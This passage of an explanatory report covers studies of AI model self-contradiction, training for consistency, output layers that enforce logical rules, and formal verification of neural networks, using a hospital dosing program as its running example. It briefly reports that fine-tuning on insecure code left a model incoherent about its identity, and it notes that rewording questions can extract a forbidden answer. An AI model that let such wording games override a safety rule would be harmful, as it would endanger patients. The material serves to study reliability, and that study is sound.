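A model might vary its answers for good reasons, such as an ambiguous question or a lack of preference. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude both explanations by writing 175 short questions that were high-stakes or had a clear answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another AI model grouped the replies so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from different groups.

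Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Most of the remaining disagreements were small. Their measure of the spread of replies is e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ and pₖ is the share of replies that take position k. It is 1 if all the replies agree, 1.22 if 19 agree and one does not, and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. The models' mean H corresponds to a value of about 1.06. Graham and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a model is coherent, and 20 replies can easily miss a rare contradiction.

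Rewording a question causes more inconsistency, at least in older models. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-4.1, several paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some combinations of model and test, up to 47% of the paraphrase sets produced conflicting results. They graded each response to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so an answer and a refusal counted as a conflict, while two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

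### Negation and other logical changes

Gu and Chen tested which changes to a question cause contradictions. They wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four variants. One variant was the contrapositive, which turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. In at least 38.6% of families, it therefore contradicted itself by getting the base question right and a variant wrong. The model got both the base question and the variant right 98.7% of the time when the variant changed the grammar from active to passive, but only 72.4% of the time when the variant was the contrapositive.

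The larger GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in 86.6% of families, both with its reasoning mode off and with it set to high. In that mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The identical totals conceal large changes:

| Kind of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation ("it is not the case that it is not true…") | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
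| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws ("not both" means "at least one is not") | 100% | 100% |
| Several steps of inference | 100% | 100% |

On the 250 quantifier questions, the reasoning mode made GPT-5.4 too cautious. It answered "cannot be determined" 119 times, and was wrong every time.

The highest rates of contradiction come from pairing a question with its negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" A model that answers "Madrid" to both has contradicted itself. The eight models tested repeated their answer in 37% to 71% of the cases where they had answered the original question correctly. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40%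 for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because people seldom ask what is *not* the capital of Spain and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

Models may repeat an answer when "not" is added to a question because their support for that answer outweighs the effect of the "not". The open models that Yoon and colleagues tested were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. Inside Google's Gemma 3 12B, a "not" in the question weakened the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthened parts that favour a familiar alternative, such as "Paris". When Yoon and colleagues artificially strengthened both effects in cases where the model had repeated itself, it changed its answer about 42% of the time.

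Richardson and colleagues found even lower scores on their probabilistic tests. Their models beat the chance level for negation on only 16% to 23% of examples. These were base models, which only continue text and have not been trained further as assistants, and the largest had 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The result is evidence about what models learn from next-word prediction, and we shouldn't read it as the contradiction rate of a current chatbot.

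In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), models did a task closer to the dosing program's. They judged whether flaws in medical studies could have biased the results, which experts do using set questions and rules. Highly capable models very rarely broke the simple conditions attached to the questions, but their direct judgements sometimes differed from those the rules produced. A dosing program could fail in the same way by correctly reporting that patient A is allergic and then recommending D.

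### The newest models

No published study seems to have tested models released since September 2026 for contradictions under negation, implication or transitivity. The nearest evidence is from Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study that measures how reliably models answer easy questions. It has 136 families of four similar questions, more than half of them with images. The strictest score requires a model to answer all four questions correctly four times each:

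| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The gap between the columns doesn't measure how often the models contradicted themselves. Averaged across the 18 models, about half of the failures on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong every time. About three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes about what an image showed. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the scores probably understate reliability on ordinary easy questions. Still, even the best models sometimes gave incompatible answers, getting a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

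### What reasoning, size and training change

Built-in reasoning often helps with symbols and logic. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55% to 97.5%. On visual tasks it rose only from 67% to 70%. More reasoning can also make a model less consistent, as it did with GPT-5.4's quantifier answers.

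Asking a model to think step by step is less useful. When Gu and Chen tried it on GPT-5.4-mini, the score rose from 60.3% to 61.7%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 older models rules that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Among models that scored above 75% without written reasoning, asking for it lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. One of their problems, which has the same structure as the dosing example, states that Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The expert answer is that these rules don't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist. Likewise, a model given only the two dosing rules should say that they don't settle what to do for patient A.

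The evidence on size is mixed but mostly favours larger models. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the smallest of three Gemma 3 models correctly changed its answer under negation in 39% of cases, the middle one in 47% and the largest in 63%. Richardson and colleagues found the opposite for transitivity, where Gemma's score fell from 81% to 40% as the models grew. The larger models gave more weight to specific facts ("a golden retriever is a dog") than to broader ones ("a golden retriever is a mammal"). People probably write the first kind more often, so this may partly reflect better prediction of text rather than worse logic. Richardson and colleagues caution against concluding that larger models reason worse.

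A third paper, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, reported that the share of a model's errors due to random variation grows with the model's size. Graham and colleagues reanalysed its data and attributed the finding to the measure of incoherence it used. That measure gives the maximum score, 1, to a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine, but only 0.125 to one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine. On four measures that are more common, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, the largest model in each of three families was more consistent than the smallest. This criticism seems right, since a measure of inconsistency shouldn't penalise a model for being correct most of the time.

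Developers can also train for consistency. One method, which *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares with several others, adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + λ × difference(P₁, P₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the model's output probabilities for two wordings of the same question, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The task loss is essential because a model could eliminate the penalty by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) instead penalises differences in the network's intermediate calculations. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes the simpler approach of training on difficult paraphrases. This made an 8-billion-parameter model fail less often across equivalent wordings, mainly because it used its existing knowledge more reliably.

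For negation, Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to shift its preferences further when it was more confident in the original answer. On questions like those in its training, the model then changed its answer when the question was negated in 97% of cases, up from 58%. On five other sets of questions the rate rose from 47% to 85%, so it still repeated its answer in 15% of cases. Its general ability barely changed. Other training methods achieved equal or higher rates, but one taught the model to keep giving the same few alternatives, and two often produced answers of the wrong type, such as something other than a city when the question was about capitals.

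Training a model for another purpose can make it less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow sets of examples. A version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself in 20 replies to "Who are you?" Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in two other versions, which were trained on politically slanted economics answers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own prescribing records should repeat any consistency tests afterwards.

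### Do occasional contradictions matter?

People contradict themselves too, and they make mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues gave each of their candidate questions to four people, who were right 80% of the time. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Each person answered a question only once, so the study doesn't show how often people contradict themselves. But it would be unreasonable to reject a model for occasional mistakes if the person who would otherwise do the work makes more.

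This is a good reply when someone will read the answer and can judge it. A writer who asks for ten titles wants them to differ, and a doctor who asks for possible diagnoses can discard the bad ones. The dosing program could also use disagreement as a warning, by asking the model the same question in several wordings and calling a doctor whenever the answers differ. This would catch some unstable answers, but not answers that are consistently wrong.

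The reply is much weaker when people act on answers without checking them, or when similar cases must get similar treatment. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 depends on how the doctor words the question. A hospital that asks for 200 recommendations a day would get one of these every five days on average, and other hospitals using the same model would have the same problem. Someone who wants a particular answer can also exploit contradictions by rewording the question. If each new wording independently has a 5% chance of producing "give D", someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting that answer at least once. For rule 2, where one wrong answer could kill a patient, a low contradiction rate isn't enough, and the hospital needs a way to make the program obey the rule however the question is worded.

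## Can a neural network be made or proved to obey a stated rule?

Designers can make a network of almost any size obey a rule about its outputs by adding a final step that removes the forbidden ones. They can also train a network in the usual way and then prove that it obeys a rule for every permitted input, but so far only for networks much simpler than a language model. Both guarantees concern the numbers that enter and leave the network. Neither guarantees, for example, that a network will correctly determine from a nurse's notes whether a patient is allergic.

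### Penalties during training

Suppose the dosing program is a network with two outputs, a score for "give D" and a score for "withhold D", each between 0 and 1. The program makes every recommendation that scores above 0.5. For patient A, the network outputs 0.8 for "give" and 0.7 for "withhold", so the program recommends both.

Designers can penalise such outputs during training. A common penalty, the semantic loss, treats the scores as independent probabilities and works out how likely the outputs are to obey the rule. Here the program recommends both with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it obeys the rule with probability 0.44. The penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. It would fall to 0.07 if training lowered the "give" score to 0.1. Designers add this penalty to the task loss with a chosen weight, as they do when they train for answer consistency, so training can leave some violations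 in place if removing them would worsen the fit too much. The penalty also has no effect once training ends, so a new patient can still get both recommendations. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that the network predicts directly after training, with no further step that applies the rule.

The penalty may also do little for accuracy. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports that it changed F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, by no more than about 0.02 on average. The gains were larger on tasks with many rules, such as Sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

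### Layers that exclude violations

A safer method is to change the outputs themselves. The designers add a last layer that caps "give" at one minus "withhold":

new "give" score = min("give", 1 − "withhold")

For patient A, the capped "give" score is min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3. The "withhold" score is 0.7, so the program recommends only that the doctor withhold D. It can never recommend both, because if the capped "give" score is above 0.5, the "withhold" score must be below 0.5. This proof doesn't use the network's weights, so it holds for any network and any patient. It does require a high enough threshold. If the program acted on any score above 0.25, it would still recommend both for patient A.

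Eleonora Giunchiglia and Thomas Lukasiewicz developed layers of this kind in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020), at first for rules that place one category inside another. For example, a program that labels a medical image "stomach" must also label it "gastrointestinal system". Their layer gives the wider category the larger of the two scores. If the network gives "stomach" 0.3 and "gastrointestinal system" 0.1, the layer raises the second score to 0.3.

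In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), the network is trained with the layer in place, which required a change to the usual loss. Suppose that an image shows the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach, and that the final score for "gastrointestinal system" is a copy of the "stomach" score. Ordinary training would then wrongly raise the "stomach" score. The modified loss lowers the "stomach" score and raises the "gastrointestinal system" score directly. The paper reports better results than the leading earlier methods on 20 standard datasets.

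The 2021 paper also allows rules that contain "not", provided that no label depends on itself through a negation. The rules "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A" break this condition because each label depends on the absence of the other, and they have two equally small solutions, A alone and B alone. When the condition holds, there is always one smallest set of labels that includes the network's predictions and obeys the rules, and the layer can compute it quickly.

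### Which recommendation survives?

A rule against recommending both "give" and "withhold" can be satisfied by dropping either one. The designers could have capped "withhold" at one minus "give", which would also have enforced the rule perfectly. Patient A's scores would then have been 0.8 for "give" and 0.2 for "withhold", and the program would have recommended the drug.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) introduced a layer that removes forbidden combinations and rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to one. If the two scores are independent, patient A's case looks like this:

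| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give and withhold | 0.56 | 0 |
| Give only | 0.24 | 0.545 |
| Withhold only | 0.14 | 0.318 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.136 |

The most probable combination that remains is "give only", so patient A gets the drug. This is reasonable given that the network scored "give" slightly higher. But the designers presumably think that giving the drug to an allergic patient is worse than wrongly withholding it, and the rule doesn't express that. They need to enforce rule 2 itself, which links the recommendation to the allergy.

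Larger sets of rules make these layers expensive. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, describe a layer that keeps the guarantee but runs faster. It works in four steps:

1. Before anyone uses the network, a program works out from the rules which later choices each earlier choice excludes.
2. The network scores the options for every choice.
3. The layer goes through the choices in an order that the designers have set. For each one, it picks the highest-scoring option that the rules and the earlier choices still allow.
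4. If a forbidden option scored higher, the layer averages the scores and puts the permitted option just ahead.

If a network gives three colours scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the rule requires the first colour, the layer with a margin of 0.01 changes the scores to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. For patient A, the result depends on the order in step 3. If "withhold" comes first, it keeps its 0.7 and the layer then excludes "give", but if "give" comes first, the patient gets the drug.

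Konathala and colleagues tested the layer on pathfinding across 30-by-30 maps from the game Warcraft. All its paths were valid. Less than 7% of the paths from faster approximate methods were valid, and the earlier exact methods ran out of time. On Sudoku the layer got 66% of boards right, so about a third of its boards must have obeyed the rules but been wrong.

Similar layers can enforce numerical rules. A limit of 5 milligrams of D per kilogram of body weight is a linear constraint that depends on the input, and *CAffNet* (2026) gives a layer that strictly enforces any number of these. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) gives a layer for curved constraints. It repeatedly adjusts the output and, under certain conditions, satisfies the constraints to any chosen tolerance. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) covers rules that mix logic and numbers, such as "if the patient is allergic, the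 dose is zero". Its guarantee holds whenever some output satisfies all the rules. The original rules 1 and 2 leave no such output for patient A, so no layer could enforce both. *DisjunctiveNet* also reports a trade-off between the tightness of the constraints and the network's accuracy.

### Constrained decoding

A program can apply a rule to a language model's output by setting the probability of every forbidden piece of text to zero before the model picks each piece. Developers use this method, constrained decoding, to make models produce valid computer code or fill in forms correctly. The hospital could use it to allow only two replies, "Give D" and "Withhold D".

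Limiting the model to permitted replies controls the form of a reply better than its meaning. Suppose the model is about to write "Give nothing, because the patient is allergic". The program allows "Give" because one of the permitted replies begins that way. It then forbids "nothing" and leaves "D" as the only way to continue, which turns a correct answer into a dangerous one. To enforce rule 2, the program should read the allergy field before the model starts and remove "Give D" from the permitted replies if the patient is allergic.

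### When the network misreads the allergy

If the network itself judges whether a patient is allergic, its outputs can obey the rule even when that judgement is wrong. Suppose the network reads the nurses' notes and produces its own score for "allergic", and a layer caps "give" at one minus this score. If the notes say that patient A once had "a bad reaction to D" and the network scores "allergic" at only 0.1, the cap is 0.9. The "give" score stays at 0.8 and patient A gets the drug. The outputs obey the rule because the network has judged the patient not allergic. *PiShield* (2024), a software package for adding such layers, guarantees that outputs obey the rules for any input, and that guarantee would hold here too.

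A network can also learn the wrong meanings for its outputs without breaking any rule. Suppose doctors withhold D from patients who are allergic or pregnant, and the network learns only from their final decisions. It could use its "allergic" output for pregnancy and its "pregnant" output for allergy, and still get every decision about D right. The mistake would show only when the hospital used the same outputs for a drug that is safe in pregnancy. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that even when a network satisfies every rule, the rules may permit several such assignments of meaning, and recommends checking whether they permit only one.

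The simplest remedy is to read the allergy directly from a field in the patient's record. The cap is then zero for every patient with the allergy listed there, and the program obeys rule 2 whatever the network has learned. The program still can't protect a patient whose allergy appears only in the notes.

### Proving a rule after training

When a rule is hard to build into a layer, or the network already exists, engineers can try to prove that the network obeys the rule. To check rule 2 for a network that reads a structured record, they would set the allergy input to 1, let age, weight and the other inputs range over all permitted values, and use a verifier to check whether any combination pushes the "give" score above 0.5. If the verifier proves that none does, the network obeys rule 2.

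Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLU units (rectified linear units). A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Here is a tiny network with two of them:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose that a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the rule is that y must never exceed 1.5. The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, works out a range for each part in turn. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule. It allows for both ReLUs being 1 at once, which is impossible because they depend on the same a and b.

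Splitting the problem into two cases solves it:

- If a − b is positive or zero, the second ReLU is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a − b is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and y = b − a, which is again at most 1.

The true maximum is therefore 1 and the network obeys the rule.

Straight-line bounds often need less splitting. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1, because a and b cancel. A method called CROWN carries such lines through the whole network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that CROWN is much tighter than intervals because it keeps the connections between variables from one layer to the next.

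In larger networks the lines leave gaps, so verifiers combine bounds with splitting. This is branch and bound:

1. Compute bounds on the output. If they prove the rule, stop.
2. Look for an input that breaks the rule. If there is one, report it.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either at the point where one ReLU switches from zero to positive or by dividing the range of an input.
4. Repeat for both halves, using the tighter bounds that the split makes possible.

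Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 undecided ReLUs there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases, though good bounds usually eliminate most of them in large groups. A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", which leaves the rule neither proved nor refuted.

### ACAS Xu

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. An experimental version used 45 small networks, each with five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, 300 ReLU units and five possible pieces of advice. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that handled ReLUs directly, and used it to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and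 some did not finish.

Verifiers have since become much faster. Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks in an annual competition, where four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. A network trained for a safety task can evidently break reasonable rules, and the verifier gives an input on which it does.

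### What verifiers could do in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and thirteen took part in the 2026 competition. In 2026, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

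These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

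The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its cases only required checking whether changing a few pixels of one photograph would change the answer. The vision transformers are two thousand times smaller, but their attention mechanism, which language models use to combine information from different parts of a text, is harder to bound tightly. The choice of cases also matters, since the people who proposed the transformer cases had removed the easy ones.

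Most of the image cases concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same for every input close to a given one. This property is much narrower than a rule such as "never give D to an allergic patient". A proof that the program treats patient A correctly, even if their temperature changes by half a degree, does not cover an allergic patient of a different age.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this tends to make them less accurate. The 2026 competition included image classifiers trained this way. One that had to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that no such change would alter the correct answer. When the permitted change was four times larger, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and the tool could prove the answer stable for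 35%. With 1,000 seconds per case, the tool failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 cases across six such classifiers.

### Can we trust the verifiers?

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and still came fourth. On the sentence classifiers, nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, which left it with 310 points out of a possible 10,800. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a set of cases that its developers had designed to expose faulty verifiers. These cases hid counterexamples where the usual searches would miss them.

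The true number of wrong proofs could be higher. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The people who selected these cases had removed any for which they could find counterexamples, so a wrong proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers in other categories, so we shouldn't yet treat all 200 cases as solved.

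Unlike Lean, most of these tools don't produce a proof that a small kernel can check, so anyone who relies on their answers has to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such proofs seem at least as important as speed for a hospital, which would rely on a single tool without twelve others to help reveal its mistakes.

Rounding can also make a network break a rule that it was proved to obey. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but networks run on hardware that rounds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1, so two programs that run the same network but add its numbers in a different order can give slightly different outputs. A verifier might correctly prove that the exact "give" score never exceeds 0.5, even though the program calculates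 0.5000001 for some patient.

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that only nearly broke the rule, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a rival that proved the property. For the dosing program, engineers could prove a stricter rule, such as a "give" score below 0.49 for all allergic patients, and separately show that rounding can't add as much as 0.01.

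### How hard is verification in principle?

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, and that a fast method for deciding the question for every network would also give fast methods for many other problems. One is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z".

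We can see the connection by writing a 3-SAT problem as a network. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and add up two kinds of terms:

- For the condition "x or y or not z", use ReLU(z − x − y). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds.
- For each input x, use x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive anywhere in between.

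The output is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 0 can also decide whether the problem has a solution. The competition includes 100 networks based on this idea, with up to 100 variables and known answers, and four tools got all of them right. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many real ones are easier.

NP-completeness alone never proved that verification must take exponential time in the worst case, though people often concluded that it must. That conclusion also depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT requires exponential time. AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. A few months earlier, Vorobyov and Ilyushin wrote that a complete verifier must use "worst-case exponential" branch and bound. Their remark described the methods that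 people use, but it no longer has support as a limit on all possible methods.

The refutation doesn't make verification easy. Nobody has shown that NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, and a faster method for 3-SAT may not give a faster verifier. Translating a network into 3-SAT adds variables for all its weights and arithmetic, which may make the problem so much larger that branch and bound on the original network is still faster.

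### How far this is from language models

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet16, but verifiers still can't handle the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about attention in the first two of the model's twelve layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound each layer separately and write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

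Even these bounds don't concern a rule like rule 2. Ladner and Althoff ask whether a simpler network that researchers use to interpret a layer still closely matches that layer's behavior when synonyms replace words in the input. They hope to verify whole models by showing that every output one layer can produce falls within the range of inputs they have checked for the next. At one layer of GPT-2, the range they could check was about five times too small. They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time. A better verifier couldn't prove stability in those cases, because the prediction does change.

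Memory is a more practical obstacle. Standard verifiers must fit the network's weights and their own calculations on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the weights over two processors, which cut peak memory by 34 to 39% for some wide networks without changing the bounds. But even a small current language model, with 14 billion parameters, is about a hundred times the size of VGGNet16.

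The inputs are also harder to describe. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A model that distinguishes 50,000 pieces of text has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are ten pieces long. No one can check them one by one, so a verifier needs a compact description of the inputs the rule covers. "The allergy field is 1" is such a description, but no comparable formula covers all the ways a nurse might write that a patient is allergic.

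The sentence classifiers in the competition show how researchers currently get around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLU units sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise medical questions that a chatbot should treat with care. For each sentence, the researchers generate variations with the same meaning and draw a box around the resulting lists. The verifier then checks whether the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but it doesn't check the language model. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. But a counterexample might be a list of numbers that no real sentence produces, and a rewording the researchers didn't generate might fall outside the box.

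*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that researchers have turned to other kinds of assurance for models of the size now in use. Some certify a filter around the model against limited changes to the prompt, and others estimate how often the model fails on a given population of prompts. Developers can also run test suites, or monitor the model in use and block actions that break an explicit rule. None of these methods proves anything about the model's internal calculations on its worst possible input.

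## Is a system's behaviour written by its designer or acquired from examples?

In every kind of system, people write part of the behaviour and a program works out the rest. The kinds differ in how much people write and how well people can foresee the rest.

| Kind of system | What people decide | What the program works out |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | Axioms, rules of inference, search strategy | Which conclusions it can prove in the time allowed |
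| Production rules | Rules, priorities, conflict resolution | Which rules fire for each patient, and in what order |
| Inductive learner | Examples, background knowledge, inductive bias | The rule or tree it will apply |
| Neural network | Layout of the network, data, objective, training method | The weights, and through them every answer |

The people who make these decisions often don't think of themselves as designing the program. The developers of CLIPS chose its conflict-resolution method long before anyone wrote the dosing rules, but under the original rules that method decides whether patient A gets the drug. An inductive learner copies the decisions of doctors who were only treating their patients. With a language model, the people who wrote the training text, the developer's staff and the hospital that writes the prompt all have some influence on its behaviour.

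The difference matters most when someone wants to change the behaviour. To protect patient A, a designer can add "and not allergic" to rule 1 and work out which recommendations will change. No single weight in a network corresponds to rule 1, so developers usually have to change the data or the objective, train the network further, and test it to find out what else has changed.

### The case for written rules

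Muehlhauser's survey for MIRI summarises a common view that testing gives some confidence in any system, but people have further ways to check a system if they can also read how it works. Galliers wrote in 1988 that people can examine a theory in the form of axioms for inconsistencies and unintended consequences. In 1993 Fox hoped that formal specifications would let AI designers predict failures before they built a system, as other engineers could. Whitby thought in 1996 that the safety problems of older, knowledge-based AI were "as nothing" compared to those of neural networks and evolved programs. He argued that we can test a network on many cases but typically can't know exactly how it works.

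Galliers's argument is much stronger for axioms than for production rules. Galliers contrasted axioms with ordinary computer code, in which important properties may belong to the whole program, so nobody can study the effect of one part by itself. Production rules that depend on firing order have the same problem. Anyone could read the rules of the manoeuvring-unit program, but their order in the file made the program declare a faulty side good, which nobody had intended. Fox also admitted that formal methods rely on designers to foresee the circumstances in which people will use a system, and that "the scope for unforeseeable interactions is vast".

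### 100,000 rules or 100,000 nodes

Muehlhauser doubted that the common view holds for systems of every size. He asked whether a logical system with 100,000 rules would be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes. In a Bayesian network, each node stands for something uncertain, such as whether a patient is infected, and probabilities link the nodes. A user can at least query such a network for the probability of infection, and Muehlhauser pointed out that a rule system may not support an equivalent query.

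Reading 100,000 rules does little to show how they interact. They form about five billion pairs, and a person who checked one pair every second, day and night, would need nearly 160 years. A program could compare them faster, but people would then rely on the program's report instead of their own understanding. They could still explain a single decision, such as why one patient got the drug, by looking up the rules that fired, even when the rule base is too large for anyone to predict its behaviour by reading it.

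Complexity is a problem in much smaller programs too. Leech and colleagues describe a study of 16 people in which access to a learned logic program let them apply a concept they couldn't work out for themselves. More complex programs were harder to use in this way.

Muehlhauser notes that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't stand for anything people recognise isn't necessarily more transparent than a large neural network. He also asks whether labels like "logic-based" reliably predict transparency, since people can write the same probabilistic model in a logic-based form or another one. These labels seem to be a rough guide at best. We could work through the network with two ReLUs by hand, but an ensemble of a hundred readable trees has too many combinations to list. Muehlhauser also asks how much transparency depends on the user interface. Doctors found ONCOCIN's tables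 easier to read than its rules, which suggests that the interface can matter a lot.

### The written part of a learned system

Leech and colleagues count control over inductive bias as a safety advantage of inductive logic programming, because designers can restrict a rule's length and the conditions it may contain. But they concede that heavy customisation approaches hand-coding, which takes expert labour, may exclude the right answer and can make the system brittle.

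Developers of language models also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec includes guidance on whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's team page *Alignment* says that its researchers develop the methods, environments and datasets that train Claude, and try to implement an ideal "assistant" persona. A chatbot's behaviour is therefore partly designed, even though nobody sets its weights by hand.

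A model has to be trained to follow one of these documents, whereas CLIPS executes its rules. Developers can train it on example conversations written to follow the document, or towards answers that another model grades highly against it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a further method from May 2026, model spec midtraining, in which developers first train a model to understand the contents of its specification. This improved how the model generalised from later alignment training.

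If such a document contained rule 2, training would make violations less likely but not impossible. The document would still be useful, because testers could compare the model's answers with it and users could see what the developer intended. But to find out what the model would do for patient A, a reader would have to test it.

### Behaviour that the examples don't show

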